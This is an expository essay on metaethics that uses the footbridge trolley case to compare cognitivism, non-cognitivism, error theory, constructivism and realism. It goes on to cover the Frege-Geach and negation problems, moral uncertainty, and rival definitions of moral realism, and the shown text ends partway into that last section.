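# Metaethical categories as a common language for comparing moral theories

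## Normative theories, metaethics and the questions that divide metaethical positions

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgments are, whether any of them are true, what would make them true, and how anyone could know. Philosophers usually distinguish it from applied ethics, which deals with particular moral problems, and normative ethics, which looks for general accounts of right and wrong. They often use a small set of metaethical terms, including cognitivism, non-cognitivism, realism and error theory, to classify a moral theory and compare it with its rivals. These terms make sense only as answers to certain questions, which are easier to understand through a concrete moral dispute.

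### Applied, normative and metaethical questions

In *The Nature and Explanatory Ambitions of Metaethics*, McPherson and Plunkett distinguish applied ethics, normative ethics and metaethics by what each tries to explain. Applied ethics tries to explain what people ought to do in a particular cluster of situations, so "Is assisted suicide permissible?" is an applied question. Normative ethics tries to explain what people ought to do as generally as possible. "Is it always permissible to promote the best outcome?" is a normative question, because an answer would cover assisted suicide along with promises, taxes and war. Metaethics tries to explain how moral thought and talk, and whatever they are about, fit into the rest of reality. "Are there moral facts?" is a metaethical question. All three example questions are lightly reworded from McPherson and Plunkett.

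Answers to applied and normative questions are first-order claims, meaning claims about what is right, wrong, good or bad, such as "lying is wrong". A normative theory is a general account of what is right or good and why, so it consists of very general first-order claims. The claim that the sentence "lying is wrong" expresses a belief belongs to metaethics, since a person can assert it without condemning any lie. Schroeder (2015), in *Normative Ethics and Metaethics*, describes this as the difference between questions within normative inquiry and questions about it. He quotes a textbook that compares the normative ethicist to a football referee, who interprets the rules, and the metaethicist to a pundit, who comments on the game.

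People can agree at one level and disagree at another. Two people can share a normative theory and still disagree about assisted suicide, and two people with opposed normative theories can hold the same view of what morality is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* points out.

### The man on the footbridge

A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen on a track and will kill them unless it is stopped. A bystander on a footbridge is standing next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley, who is leaning over the railing. A small shove would make him fall in front of the trolley, killing him but saving the five. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) reported that everybody to whom she had put this case said the shove would be impermissible. She had used a version of the footbridge case in a 1976 paper, in which, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis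 Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020), she also coined the phrase "the trolley problem".

The numbers, five lives against one, cannot fully explain that verdict, because a second case with the same numbers gets a different verdict. Suppose the bystander stands at a switch and can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Thomson thought he may turn it, and everyone she asked about a trolley driver in a similar position said the driver may turn it.

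Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if, and because, it has the best outcome. Portmore, in *Consequentialism*, imagines a believer who holds that acts are permissible because God does not forbid them, and that God forbids exactly those acts that fail to bring about the most good. She and the consequentialist agree about the permissibility of every act anyone could perform. She is not a consequentialist, though, because she has a different account of what makes those acts right.

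In the footbridge case, a simple consequentialist, who judges acts one by one and counts the lives, would say to push the man. One death is a better outcome than five, provided pushing him has no other effect that tips the balance, such as a panic that kills more people. The paradigm of consequentialism is classic utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides that theory into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. A philosopher can drop the claim that only pleasure is good, or the claim that acts should be judged directly and not through rules, and still count as a consequentialist on most definitions. Some of these revised theories imply that the man should not be pushed.

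Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome. In the footbridge case, a deontologist says that the bystander should not push. She can agree that five deaths are worse than one, but she denies that this comparison settles what the bystander may do.

Deontologists disagree about what determines whether an act is permissible. Thomson focuses on the means. Shoving a person off a bridge infringes his right, even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley on to a side track does not in itself infringe anyone's right. Other deontologists focus on intentions and forbid intending an evil, even as a means to something good. Many would also allow exceptions if the stakes were high enough. *Deontological Ethics* (2007), Larry Alexander and Michael Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes "threshold" deontologists, who would not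 torture an innocent person to save two others but might do so to save a thousand. The deontologist in this example makes no exception to save five.

### Four questions about one sentence

The deontologist says that pushing the man is wrong, and the consequentialist denies it. Four questions about the sentence "Pushing the man is wrong" are enough to separate the main metaethical positions. The questions are asked in order because some answers to earlier ones mean that later ones don't arise.

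The first is whether the sentence is truth-apt, meaning capable of being true or false. "The cat is on the mat" is truth-apt, but the command "Shut the door" is not. A truth-apt sentence expresses a proposition, which is the claim that someone makes by asserting it. An English speaker and a French speaker can assert the same proposition in different words. We can ask whether the deontologist's sentence is truth-apt without knowing whether pushing is wrong. Its grammar resembles that of "Pushing the man is difficult", but grammar may mislead. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer held that a person who says "Stealing money is wrong" might as well say "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of disapproval, an example that Richard Joyce repeats in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. Translated in the same way, the deontologist's sentence becomes "Pushing the man!!", which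 is neither true nor false.

The second question is what state of mind the sentence expresses. A belief represents things as being a certain way, so it can be true or false. A desire-like attitude, such as wanting, approving or disapproving, can be satisfied or frustrated, but not true or false. If a trolley rolls on, someone who believed it would stop was mistaken, while someone who only wanted it to stop is disappointed but has made no mistake. Cognitivism is the view that moral sentences are truth-apt and express beliefs. Non-cognitivism is the view that they express attitudes such as approval, or prescriptions, rather than beliefs.

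Newcomers often misunderstand the word "express" here. "I disapprove of pushing" reports an attitude, and is true or false depending on the speaker's state of mind. A groan of disapproval expresses the same attitude without reporting it. Non-cognitivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes in the way the groan does. A person who thinks that "Pushing the man is wrong" means "I disapprove of pushing the man" is therefore a cognitivist, though an unusual one. McPherson and Plunkett use a view of this kind as their teaching example. On this view, which they call Simple Subjectivism, to judge something good is to believe that one approves of it.

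If moral sentences are truth-apt, the third question is whether any of them are true. Error theorists think none is, because moral sentences purport to state facts that do not exist. Chemists who explained burning by a substance named phlogiston were likewise trying to state facts, but there was no phlogiston. Joyce compares error theory to atheism. An atheist usually accepts that "God loves you" purports to be true but thinks that the world does not contain what would make it true. To an error theorist, the deontologist on the bridge is mistaken in calling the push wrong, because nothing has the property of wrongness. The consequentialist who replies that pushing is morally required is also mistaken, because nothing is morally required.

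The fourth question is for those who think that some moral sentences are true. What makes them true, and does it depend on anyone's mind? Joyce offers the example of a diamond. That it consists of carbon does not depend on what people think, and they could all be wrong about it. That it is worth $1,000 does depend on them, because if everyone thought it worth more, it would be worth more. Constructivism places moral truth on the side of the mind, though seldom in so simple a way as the price of a diamond. It is the view that moral truths are fixed by the outcome of a procedure of reasoning or by the standpoint of an agent. A constructivist might say that pushing is wrong because fully rational people, choosing principles to live by, would choose some that forbid it. Against this, a moral realist in the stronger sense says that if pushing is wrong, it is wrong whatever anyone thinks or would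 agree to. (Moral realism in the minimal sense requires only that some moral sentences are literally true, so it leaves room for constructivists.)

On any view, the footbridge case involves mental facts, such as the bystander's intention and the man's fear as he falls, and most people think these bear on how bad the push would be. Realists can accept this, but they deny that wrongness is mind-dependent in the sense that anyone's attitudes or agreements supply the standard by which the push counts as wrong.

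| Position | Are moral sentences truth-apt? | What do they express? | Are any true? | What makes them true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cognitivism | No | Desire-like attitudes or prescriptions | No, by default | The question does not arise |
| Error theory | Yes | Beliefs | No | Nothing; the facts they need do not exist |
| Constructivism | Yes | Beliefs | Some are | A procedure of reasoning or an agent's standpoint, so it depends on minds |
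| Realism (stronger sense) | Yes | Beliefs | Some are | Facts that hold whatever anyone thinks |

The yes-and-no pattern follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), which uses two questions: whether moral claims purport to report facts, and whether some of those claims are true. The column on minds follows Joyce.

The table simplifies philosophers' actual views. Many recent non-cognitivists are willing to call moral sentences true, because they think calling a sentence true adds nothing to what it says, and they would object to the two "no" answers in the first row. Simple Subjectivism has no row, but its answers are nearly the same as constructivism's. Realists divide into naturalists, who hold that moral properties are of the kind the sciences study, and non-naturalists, who deny this.

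Relativism, perhaps the best-known metaethical word outside philosophy, does not appear. A relativist holds that the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group in question. Joyce argues that this is different from mind-dependence. He imagines someone who thinks that members of different castes have different duties and that this is just how the universe objectively is, which makes that person both a relativist and a realist.

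### The hope of neutral ground

The two people on the footbridge struggle to find a common starting point because she appeals to the man's rights, he appeals to the outcome, and each thinks the other is assuming what is in dispute. The four questions mention neither rights nor outcomes, so anyone can ask them about any moral theory in the same words and compare the answers. This is a large part of the attraction of metaethical categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* says that many have taken metaethics to be a "crucial neutral background" for assessing competing moral views. Some metaethicists go further and hold that their work makes no substantive moral assumptions.

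Plato's *Republic*, the entry's main illustration, shows how metaethical and normative questions might be separated. Glaucon suggests that justice is a human invention that people adopt for the sake of peace, and Socrates answers that it is a standard independent of any invention. Neither view settles what justice requires. Someone who agrees with Socrates may think that justice demands respect for others, or that it demands that we promote their happiness. The independence thesis is the general claim that no metaethical position commits its holder to any first-order moral claim, or the reverse. Schroeder, for one, thinks this thesis is mistaken.

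Philosophers also hoped that metaethical categories would help them understand disagreement itself. It makes little sense to ask which of two people is right before knowing that they contradict each other. Suppose that by "wrong" the deontologist means "infringes someone's right", and the consequentialist means "has a worse outcome than some alternative". Then both may speak truly when she calls the push wrong and he denies it, and they are talking past each other. McPherson and Plunkett count the appearance of genuine moral disagreement among the things that a metaethical theory has to explain or explain away. A metaethical category comes with an account of what the disagreement is. A cognitivist can say that the two have conflicting beliefs about one subject, while a non-cognitivist can say that their attitudes clash, as when one person wants the window open and another wants it shut.

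The account may be wrong, and the categories may misdescribe what rivals disagree about. Suppose that both people on the bridge are realists in the stronger sense. They give the same four answers, so they fall in the same row of the table, which doesn't record their disagreement over whether to push the man. Now suppose that she is a realist and he is a non-cognitivist. The table records a difference, but it may not be the one that started their argument. Alexander and Moore hold that a deontologist can be a realist, an expressivist (the main modern kind of non-cognitivist) or a constructivist, so she could change rows and still refuse to push. Someone who sorted moral theories by row would conclude that the second pair are further apart than the first, though both pairs are having the same argument about whether to push.

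It is also not obvious that the four questions share a single subject. The debate over realism assumes a range of claims that all sides recognise as moral, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on realism concedes that it is "strikingly hard" to say accurately which claims those are. The deontologist may think of morality as what people owe to one another, and the consequentialist as whatever makes the world go best. Asking whether "Pushing the man is wrong" is truth-apt assumes that the sentence means the same thing to both of them, but whether it does is part of what a comparison of their theories ought to find out. The questions may not be neutral either. The encyclopedia's entry on metaethics calls it "dubious" that any view recognisably about the nature of ethics could avoid substantive moral assumptions altogether. If none could, the metaethical categories used to compare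 the two theories may already favour one of them.

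## Cognitivism and non-cognitivism

Non-cognitivism combines two claims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*. Non-cognitivists usually accept both. Semantic nonfactualism is the claim that moral sentences, such as "Pushing the man is wrong", do not express propositions and so have no truth conditions in any substantial sense. Psychological non-cognitivism is the claim that the state of mind people express with a moral sentence is not a belief.

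### One thesis without the other

The sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is truth-apt, and it is untrue because Holmes never existed. But someone who says it does not believe that such a man lives there, and she has made no mistake. Hermeneutic fictionalists think that ordinary moral talk already works like this. For them, the deontologist's sentence about the man on the footbridge is truth-apt and strictly speaking untrue, but she uses it to express something other than a belief, perhaps an intention to act as if pushing were wrong. They therefore accept psychological non-cognitivism and reject semantic nonfactualism. Error theorists agree that the sentence is truth-apt and untrue, but they think that she believes what she says and is mistaken.

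One objection is that the deontologist would not accept this description of herself. A reader of detective stories will say that Holmes did not really exist, but the deontologist will say that pushing really is wrong.

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept the opposite combination, which they call nondescriptivist cognitivism. They think the deontologist really believes that pushing is wrong, but that her belief does not represent the world and her sentence does not attribute a genuine property to the push. Many philosophers follow David Hume in dividing states of mind into those that represent the world, such as beliefs, and those that do not, such as desires. Horgan and Timmons instead say there are two kinds of belief, only one of which represents the world. They argue that making a moral judgment feels like forming a belief. Critics can reply that a state of mind that represents nothing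 is not a belief, and that Horgan and Timmons have only changed the meaning of the word.

If both views are coherent, the two theses are logically independent. Someone who learns only that a philosopher is "not a standard cognitivist" doesn't know whether the philosopher's claim is about sentences or about minds.

### What the deontologist means, according to Ayer, Stevenson and Gibbard

Non-cognitivists also have to say what moral sentences do mean, and they disagree about this. A. J. Ayer, whose view is called emotivism, was a logical positivist. Logical positivists held that a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or if observation could in principle test it. "Pushing him will kill him" passes this test. But once two people agree about everything that will happen if the man falls, no further observation seems to show whether pushing him is wrong. G. E. Moore had also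 persuaded many philosophers that "wrong" cannot be translated into testable terms such as "causes more pain than pleasure", because a competent speaker can agree that an act causes more pain than pleasure and still sensibly ask whether it is wrong. Ayer concluded that "wrong" adds nothing to what a sentence states, so he would have reduced "Pushing him is wrong" to "Pushing him!!"

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, C. L. Stevenson thought that people make moral claims more to influence one another than to inform one another. He wanted to explain the "magnetism" of these claims, their close connection with motivation, and proposed that moral words have emotive meaning, "the immediate aura of feeling which hovers about a word". On this account, "Pushing him is wrong" expresses the speaker's disapproval and tends to arouse disapproval in the listener.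 Stevenson rejected the view that the sentence reports the speaker's disapproval, partly because it would turn ethics into a branch of psychology. If wrongness were only a matter of what people disapprove of, introspection or a popular vote could settle whether to push.

Allan Gibbard's theory is an example of expressivism in the narrower, modern sense. Early non-cognitivists mostly discussed simple moral sentences, but expressivists try to explain the meaning of every sentence that contains a moral word by the state of mind it expresses. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard proposed that the basic state is accepting norms, which are rules that forbid, permit or require acts described in factual terms. To call something rational is, roughly, to express acceptance of norms that permit it. On his account, an act is wrong if it falls short of standards that a person in a normal state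 of mind would be blameworthy for violating intentionally or negligently. A person is blameworthy if it would be rational for her to feel guilty and for other people to resent her. So "Pushing him is wrong" expresses, roughly, acceptance of norms that permit whoever breaks the standard to feel guilty and everyone else to resent them.

On this view, the deontologist does not have to feel anything when she makes a moral judgment. She can accept that resentment would make sense even when she is too tired to resent anyone. This is harder to explain if her sentence only expresses a feeling.

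In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard replaced acceptance of norms with planning. On the later theory, the deontologist expresses something like a plan that rules out pushing for anyone in the bystander's circumstances. She may never stand on such a bridge, but Gibbard argued that people need to make plans for situations they will never face, including other people's, and that a language for thinking about these plans would work much as moral language does. (R. M. Hare, the other leading non-cognitivist of the mid-twentieth century, compared moral sentences to commands addressed to everyone.)

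### The argument from motivation

Ayer's reason for being a non-cognitivist depended on a theory of meaning that few philosophers still hold. The argument that has lasted concerns motivation. Suppose the deontologist says that pushing is wrong and then, with no apparent reluctance, pushes the man. Most people would doubt that she meant what she said. By contrast, nobody would doubt that she believed the trolley was moving because she showed no inclination to do anything about it. The argument goes as follows:

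1. Anyone who judges an act to be wrong is motivated to some degree not to do it, and the judgment is enough by itself to guarantee this.
2. No belief is enough by itself to motivate anyone. A belief motivates a person only in combination with a desire.
3. So the judgment that an act is wrong is not a belief, or at least not merely a belief.

The first premise is a strong form of judgment internalism, and the second is the Humean theory of motivation. The conclusion follows from them, so a cognitivist has to reject one of the premises.

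Depression is a difficulty for the first premise. During a severe depression, a man who has visited his sick mother every week may feel no motivation to go, while still judging that he ought to and despising himself for staying in bed. The amoralist, a more extreme case, agrees that lying is wrong and understands what that means, but doesn't care.

Hare replied that the amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean "what other people call wrong". This may be true of some amoralists, but it is hard to believe about the depressed man. He meant "ought" in the usual way before he fell ill, and nothing suggests that he now means only that other people think he ought to go. Another reply compares moral claims to apologies. People can apologise without feeling sorry, and in the same way an amoralist might say that lying is wrong without disapproving of it, even though the sentence's conventional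 function is to express disapproval. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the analogy breaks down for people who judge something wrong without saying so, since we would not describe a man who apologises without remorse as being sorry.

Many internalists have therefore weakened the premise. Michael Smith, for instance, holds that moral judgments motivate people insofar as they are rational, and depression can make people less than rational. The weaker premise is much more plausible, but it no longer supports the conclusion. If someone can judge that an act is wrong without being motivated, the judgment may be a belief that motivates rational people. The weaker premise is also awkward for non-cognitivists, because if judging an act wrong is having an attitude against it, irrational people who make the judgment must have the attitude too.

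Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and others dispute the second premise. An opponent of the Humean theory might say that when a passer-by jumps in to save a drowning child, her belief that the child needs help explains why she jumps. We can add that she wanted to help, but perhaps that only means that the belief moved her. Humeans answer that a belief is supposed to fit the world, so a person should give it up when the evidence is against it. A desire is a disposition to make the world fit it, so a person has no reason to give it up just because the world does not yet fit. Humeans think no single state could be both, though their opponents regard this as the point in dispute.

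A cognitivist can even accept slightly looser versions of both premises. Suppose that Simple Subjectivism is true, so that "Lying is wrong" means "I disapprove of lying". People are usually right about their own attitudes, so the belief that one disapproves of lying will nearly always come with disapproval. Other cognitivists, such as David Copp, say that moral sentences express attitudes as well as beliefs. So although non-cognitivists can easily explain the close connection between moral judgment and motivation, they are not the only ones who can explain it.

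### The Frege-Geach problem

Ayer and Stevenson were mainly concerned with sentences that people assert. In 1965 Peter Geach pointed out that the same words also appear inside longer sentences, where nobody is asserting them. The standard example is a short argument:

1. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

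The argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises is committed to the conclusion. Non-cognitivists have to explain why.

On Ayer's account, the second premise means "Lying!!" and expresses disapproval of lying. But a person can accept the first premise without disapproving of lying. A liar might say, "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong too, but I don't think either of them is." He expresses no disapproval, so expressing disapproval can't be what "lying is wrong" means in the conditional. If the words mean something else there, the argument equivocates. Someone would make the same mistake by arguing that if this is a bank, we can withdraw money here, that this is a bank (meaning the side of a river), and so we can withdraw money here.

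Cognitivists have no such difficulty. "It is snowing" expresses the same proposition when someone asserts it and when it appears in "If it is snowing, the children will want to play outside." Geach took this point about assertion from Gottlob Frege, so the problem is named after both of them. Non-cognitivists deny that moral sentences express propositions, so they need something else that stays the same from one premise to the next.

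The problem also arises outside conditionals. "Is lying wrong?", "I wonder whether lying is wrong" and "Either lying is wrong or it isn't" all contain the words without expressing disapproval. Minimalists about truth can easily explain "It is true that lying is wrong", because they hold that it adds nothing to "Lying is wrong", but most of the other sentences don't contain the word "true". People also understand moral sentences they have never heard before, presumably because they work out the meaning from the parts. A separate explanation for each kind of sentence would not account for that.

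### Blackburn's higher-order attitudes

Simon Blackburn suggested in 1984 that a moral conditional expresses an attitude about other attitudes. Someone who says "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" approves of letting disapproval of lying lead to disapproval of getting him to lie. A cheerful liar can have this higher-order attitude, because he can approve of that link without disapproving of lying.

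Someone who accepts both premises but not the conclusion disapproves of lying, and she approves of letting that disapproval lead to disapproval of getting her brother to lie, but she doesn't disapprove of getting him to lie. Blackburn says she has a "fractured sensibility", and he thinks this is what is wrong with accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion.

Several philosophers, including Bob Hale and Nick Zangwill, objected that this is the wrong kind of fault. A man might disapprove of gossip, and approve of people who extend that disapproval to listening to gossip, yet be unable to disapprove of listening. He fails to live up to something he admires, which is perhaps a defect of character but not a contradiction. Similarly, a person who says "It is raining but I don't believe that it is" makes a very odd remark, but it could be true. Blackburn needed to explain why someone who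 accepts the two premises about lying and denies the conclusion has made a mistake in logic.

Gibbard's theory avoids attitudes about attitudes by considering every possible combination of a complete set of facts and a complete plan for what to do in any circumstances. "Lying is wrong" rules out every combination whose plan permits lying. "If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong" rules out the combinations whose plan forbids lying but permits getting your brother to lie. In every combination that remains, the plan forbids getting your brother to lie, so anyone who accepts both premises has ruled out every way of rejecting the conclusion. This looks much more like ordinary logic. But it assumes that forbidding an act is inconsistent with permitting it, and Schroeder argues that expressivists have not justified this assumption.

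### The negation problem and its price

In *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation* (2008), Schroeder argued that expressivists had not explained why "Murdering is wrong" and "Murdering is not wrong" are inconsistent, and that three leading attempts, including Gibbard's, fail. The puzzle comes from Nicholas Unwin, who noticed that "not" can go in three places in a sentence such as "Jones thinks that lying is wrong". The three results mean different things, so an expressivist needs a different state of mind for each. But if thinking that lying is wrong is just disapproving of lying, the sentence becomes "Jones disapproves of lying", which has only two places for "not".

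| Sentence about Jones | If Jones's attitude is disapproval | If Jones's attitude is "being for" |
|---|---|---|
| Jones thinks that lying is wrong | Jones disapproves of lying | Jones is for blaming for lying |
| Jones does not think that lying is wrong | Jones does not disapprove of lying | Jones is not for blaming for lying |
| Jones thinks that not lying is wrong | Jones disapproves of not lying | Jones is for blaming for not lying |
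| Jones thinks that lying is not wrong | No place left for "not" | Jones is for not blaming for lying |

An expressivist could fill the gap with a new attitude and say that Jones tolerates lying. But then she has to explain why tolerating lying is inconsistent with disapproving of it. The clearest cases of inconsistency involve a single attitude towards contradictory things, such as believing that it is snowing and also that it is not, or intending to go home and also intending not to. Schroeder calls this A-type inconsistency. Disapproval and toleration are different attitudes towards the same thing, so their conflict would be B-type. Their conflict seems obvious, but perhaps only because we think of toleration as judging that something is not wrong, which is what the expressivist is trying to explain.

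Schroeder's repair, in the right-hand column, divides disapproval into a general positive attitude, which he calls being for, and the object of that attitude, in this case blaming people for lying. The extra part makes room for the missing "not". Being for blaming and being for not blaming are also the same attitude towards contradictory things, so the inconsistency is A-type. He argues that this is the only way to avoid the problem.

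Schroeder still has to assume that being for is like belief and intention, in that being for two inconsistent things is itself inconsistent. Not every attitude is like this, since someone can consistently wonder whether it is snowing and also wonder whether it is not. *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* describes a rival theory that accepts B-type inconsistency and explains what moral words mean by rules about which attitudes one may infer from their use.

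The larger problem comes from sentences that are only partly moral, such as "Either lying is wrong or it is snowing." If one half expresses being for and the other expresses an ordinary belief, the expressivist needs a third state of mind that combines them, along with rules for its logic. Schroeder's solution is to treat ordinary belief as a kind of being for as well. To believe that it is snowing is, roughly, to be for proceeding as if it is snowing. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) point out in *Moral Uncertainty*, a book about how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is correct, that Schroeder admits this has many drawbacks, and they expect many expressivists to be reluctant to accept it. Schroeder's solution also undermines the argument from motivation, which depended on a sharp contrast between beliefs and states such as desire. If believing that it is snowing is itself a desire-like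 state, expressivists can no longer use that contrast to show that moral judgments are special.

Hybrid theorists try to avoid these problems by holding that each moral sentence expresses a belief as well as an attitude. On one version, a speaker who says that lying is wrong attributes some property to lying and expresses disapproval of things with that property. The beliefs then explain most of the logical relations between moral sentences, as they do for cognitivists. But if the property depends on what the speaker disapproves of, it will vary between speakers, and the beliefs of the two people on the footbridge would not conflict. Copp and others avoid this by keeping the property the same for everyone, but then, like other cognitivists, they have to say which property it is.

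Even a complete logic of attitudes might not explain how moral premises can justify factual conclusions. Suppose that someone accepts "If hitting Sam is wrong, George will do it", because George enjoys misbehaving. She then comes to think that hitting Sam is wrong, and concludes that George will hit him. According to non-cognitivists, only her attitude to hitting Sam has changed. Cian Dorr objected in 2002 that her reasoning would be a kind of wishful thinking, because she bases a belief about what George will do on an attitude rather than evidence. Some non-cognitivists reply that she can rationally accept the conditional only if she expects to change her mind about hitting Sam in response to facts that are also evidence about George.

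### How confident, and how wrong

People often have some confidence in more than one moral theory. Suppose that a bystander on the footbridge is 30 percent confident in a deontological theory on which pushing the man would be 10 units worse than doing nothing. She is 70 percent confident in a consequentialist theory on which doing nothing would be 4 units worse than pushing, one for each additional life lost. Suppose also that the two theories share a unit, though this is not obvious. If she weights each theory's stakes by her confidence in it, she gets 0.3 × 10 = 3 against pushing and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 in favour, so she narrowly decides not to push. To do this, she must distinguish how confident she is that an act is wrong from how wrong it would be.

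In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002), Michael Smith argued that non-cognitivists can't distinguish three ways in which moral judgments vary. Certitude is how confident a person is in the judgment, importance is how good or bad she judges the thing to be, and robustness is how stable her confidence is when she gets new information. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (Makins 2021) gives the example of someone who has no more doubt about the wrongness of lying than about the wrongness of torturing the innocent, but judges torture to be much worse. Robustness differs from both certitude and importance. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe someone whose strong moral opinions change with the newspaper she is reading, so she has a lot of certitude and very little robustness.

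For a cognitivist, certitude is how strongly a person believes that an act is wrong, and importance is how wrong she believes it is. Smith argued that desires vary in only two relevant ways, strength and stability over time. Stability can stand in for robustness, but strength would have to stand in for both certitude and importance. If the bystander's moral judgment is just a desire not to push, with strength 3, we can't tell whether she is 30 percent confident that pushing is very wrong or completely sure that it is somewhat wrong. In the first case, she has good reason to keep thinking about whether deontology is true.

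One reply is to add a second layer of desire. Mary's desire to keep her promises could represent how important she thinks it is, and her desire to have that desire could represent how confident she is. Smith objected that it would be equally reasonable for the first desire to represent confidence and the second importance. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord add an example in which a demon threatens to harm your family unless you want to keep your promises. You would then strongly desire to want to keep them, but the threat would not make you more confident that you ought to.

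Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, and Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, replied that non-cognitivists may appeal to beliefs, as long as those beliefs are not about moral facts. In Lenman's version, a person who wonders whether something is wrong is wondering whether a cleverer and better-informed version of himself would be against it. Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would want him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether his improved self would want him to marry. His certitude is his confidence about what his improved self would want, and importance is how strongly his improved self would want it. The account is still non-cognitivist because Lenman's regard for his improved self is a desire.

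But someone can be sure what her improved self would want and still wonder whether it would be right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that Lenman can explain uncertainty about a matter of fact but not fundamental moral uncertainty. Ridge saw a version of this problem in 2003 and admitted that confidence in one's basic conception of the good was harder to account for. He replied that such cases were few and that common sense might not recognise this kind of confidence. But the bystander who divides her confidence between deontology and consequentialism seems to be one of those cases.

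Ridge later proposed that certitude also depends on how strongly a person wants to follow her ideal advisor, compared with her other desires. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson pointed out that, on this view, anyone who fell in love would become less sure of all her moral judgments, because her other desires would have grown stronger. In *Normative certitude for expressivists* (2018), Ridge called this implication "insane" and gave up the proposal.

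Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, uses Schroeder's theory, in which a moral judgement has two parts, being for and blaming. A person who is certain that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming people weakly for it. Someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a serious wrong is weakly for blaming people strongly for it. Sepielli argues that any non-cognitivist theory with a chance of solving the Frege-Geach problem can also answer Smith. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that being for is supposed to be a motivating state, so a listless person who has become less strongly for everything would be less certain that charity is good, even though she could lose interest in morality without losing confidence in her moral views.

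Makins denies that desires have only two dimensions. Since the 1970s, some psychologists have measured positive and negative attitudes towards the same thing on separate scales, because a person can have strong feelings both for and against it. He thinks this ambivalence can play the role of moral doubt. But a person may be ambivalent without being in doubt. The deontologist on the footbridge may care a great deal about the five workmen, and count their deaths as a serious moral reason to push, without doubting that pushing is wrong.

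Ridge's 2018 proposal is the simplest of these replies. Philosophers who study degrees of belief commonly measure a person's confidence by the bets she would accept, where a bet is any choice that risks something she cares about on a claim being true. Ridge argues that this kind of confidence lies in how a person's attitudes and choices fit together as a whole, and that it was a mistake to look for it inside each moral judgment. A non-cognitivist can then give the same account of moral confidence as a cognitivist, and can compare someone's confidence that utilitarianism is true with her confidence that it will rain.

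It isn't clear what would count as winning a bet on utilitarianism. James Dreier has suggested that neither cognitivists nor non-cognitivists can explain this. Ridge thinks both can do better, but he concedes that cognitivists have an advantage. A cognitivist can apply her account of confidence in ordinary beliefs directly to moral judgments, since she thinks they are ordinary beliefs about a different subject. A non-cognitivist has to show that the account also works for attitudes, and whether Ridge can show this depends on which account of ordinary confidence is correct.

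## Moral realism and its rival definitions

Most cognitivists think that some moral sentences are true. Whether this makes them moral realists depends on what "realist" means. Dunaway points out in *Realism and Objectivity* that the word is a term of art with no exact equivalent in ordinary English, so it is hard to accuse any philosopher of misusing it. Philosophers mainly disagree about whether a realist must also think that moral truths are independent of people's minds.

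### Sayre-McCord's map

In *The Many Moral Realisms*, Sayre-McCord (1986) wanted to classify positions in the realism debate in a way that would work equally well for science, mathematics and law. He defines a realist about a subject as someone who accepts that sentences about it, literally construed, are literally true or false, and that some of them are literally true. Non-cognitivists reject the first claim, while error theorists accept it but reject the second.

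The word "literally" matters in both places. To construe "Pushing the man is wrong" literally is to take it to mean what people mean by it. A philosopher who gives "wrong" a new meaning and finds that some acts are wrong in that sense has not shown that anything people ordinarily say about morality is true. A philosopher who says that moral sentences are true "in a sense", but not in the way "The trolley is moving" is true, is not a realist.

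People who accept both claims can still disagree about the truth-conditions of moral sentences, meaning the circumstances in which they would be true. Sayre-McCord calls truth-conditions subjectivist if they essentially involve an individual, such as the speaker, through her desires. They are intersubjectivist if they essentially involve the conventions or practices of a group, and objectivist if they need not mention people at all. G. E. Moore, an objectivist, thought that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either.

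This definition of realism allows all three kinds of truth-condition, and Sayre-McCord defends the point with examples from outside ethics. A report that someone's knee hurts is true because of that person's state of mind, but someone who thinks that people really feel pain is surely a realist about pain. Whether parking on a street is illegal depends on the local laws, yet it can be literally true that it is illegal. If realism required independence from minds, no one could be a realist about psychology.

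Dunaway also thinks that the requirement fails for psychology, but for nearly the opposite reason. Nothing depends on itself, so mental facts as a whole do not depend on mental facts, and every theory of the mind meets the requirement. Even behaviourism does, although behaviourists think that being in pain is just being disposed to wince, groan and so on, and most philosophers would call them anti-realists about pain.

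Requiring mind-independence only in ethics would avoid both objections, but "realist" would then mean one thing in debates about morality and another in debates about pain or electrons. Sayre-McCord and Dunaway both want a single meaning.

### The case for requiring mind-independence

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) defines realism about value as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She uses "evaluative attitudes" to mean desires, approval and disapproval, and judgments about what is good, right or worth doing.

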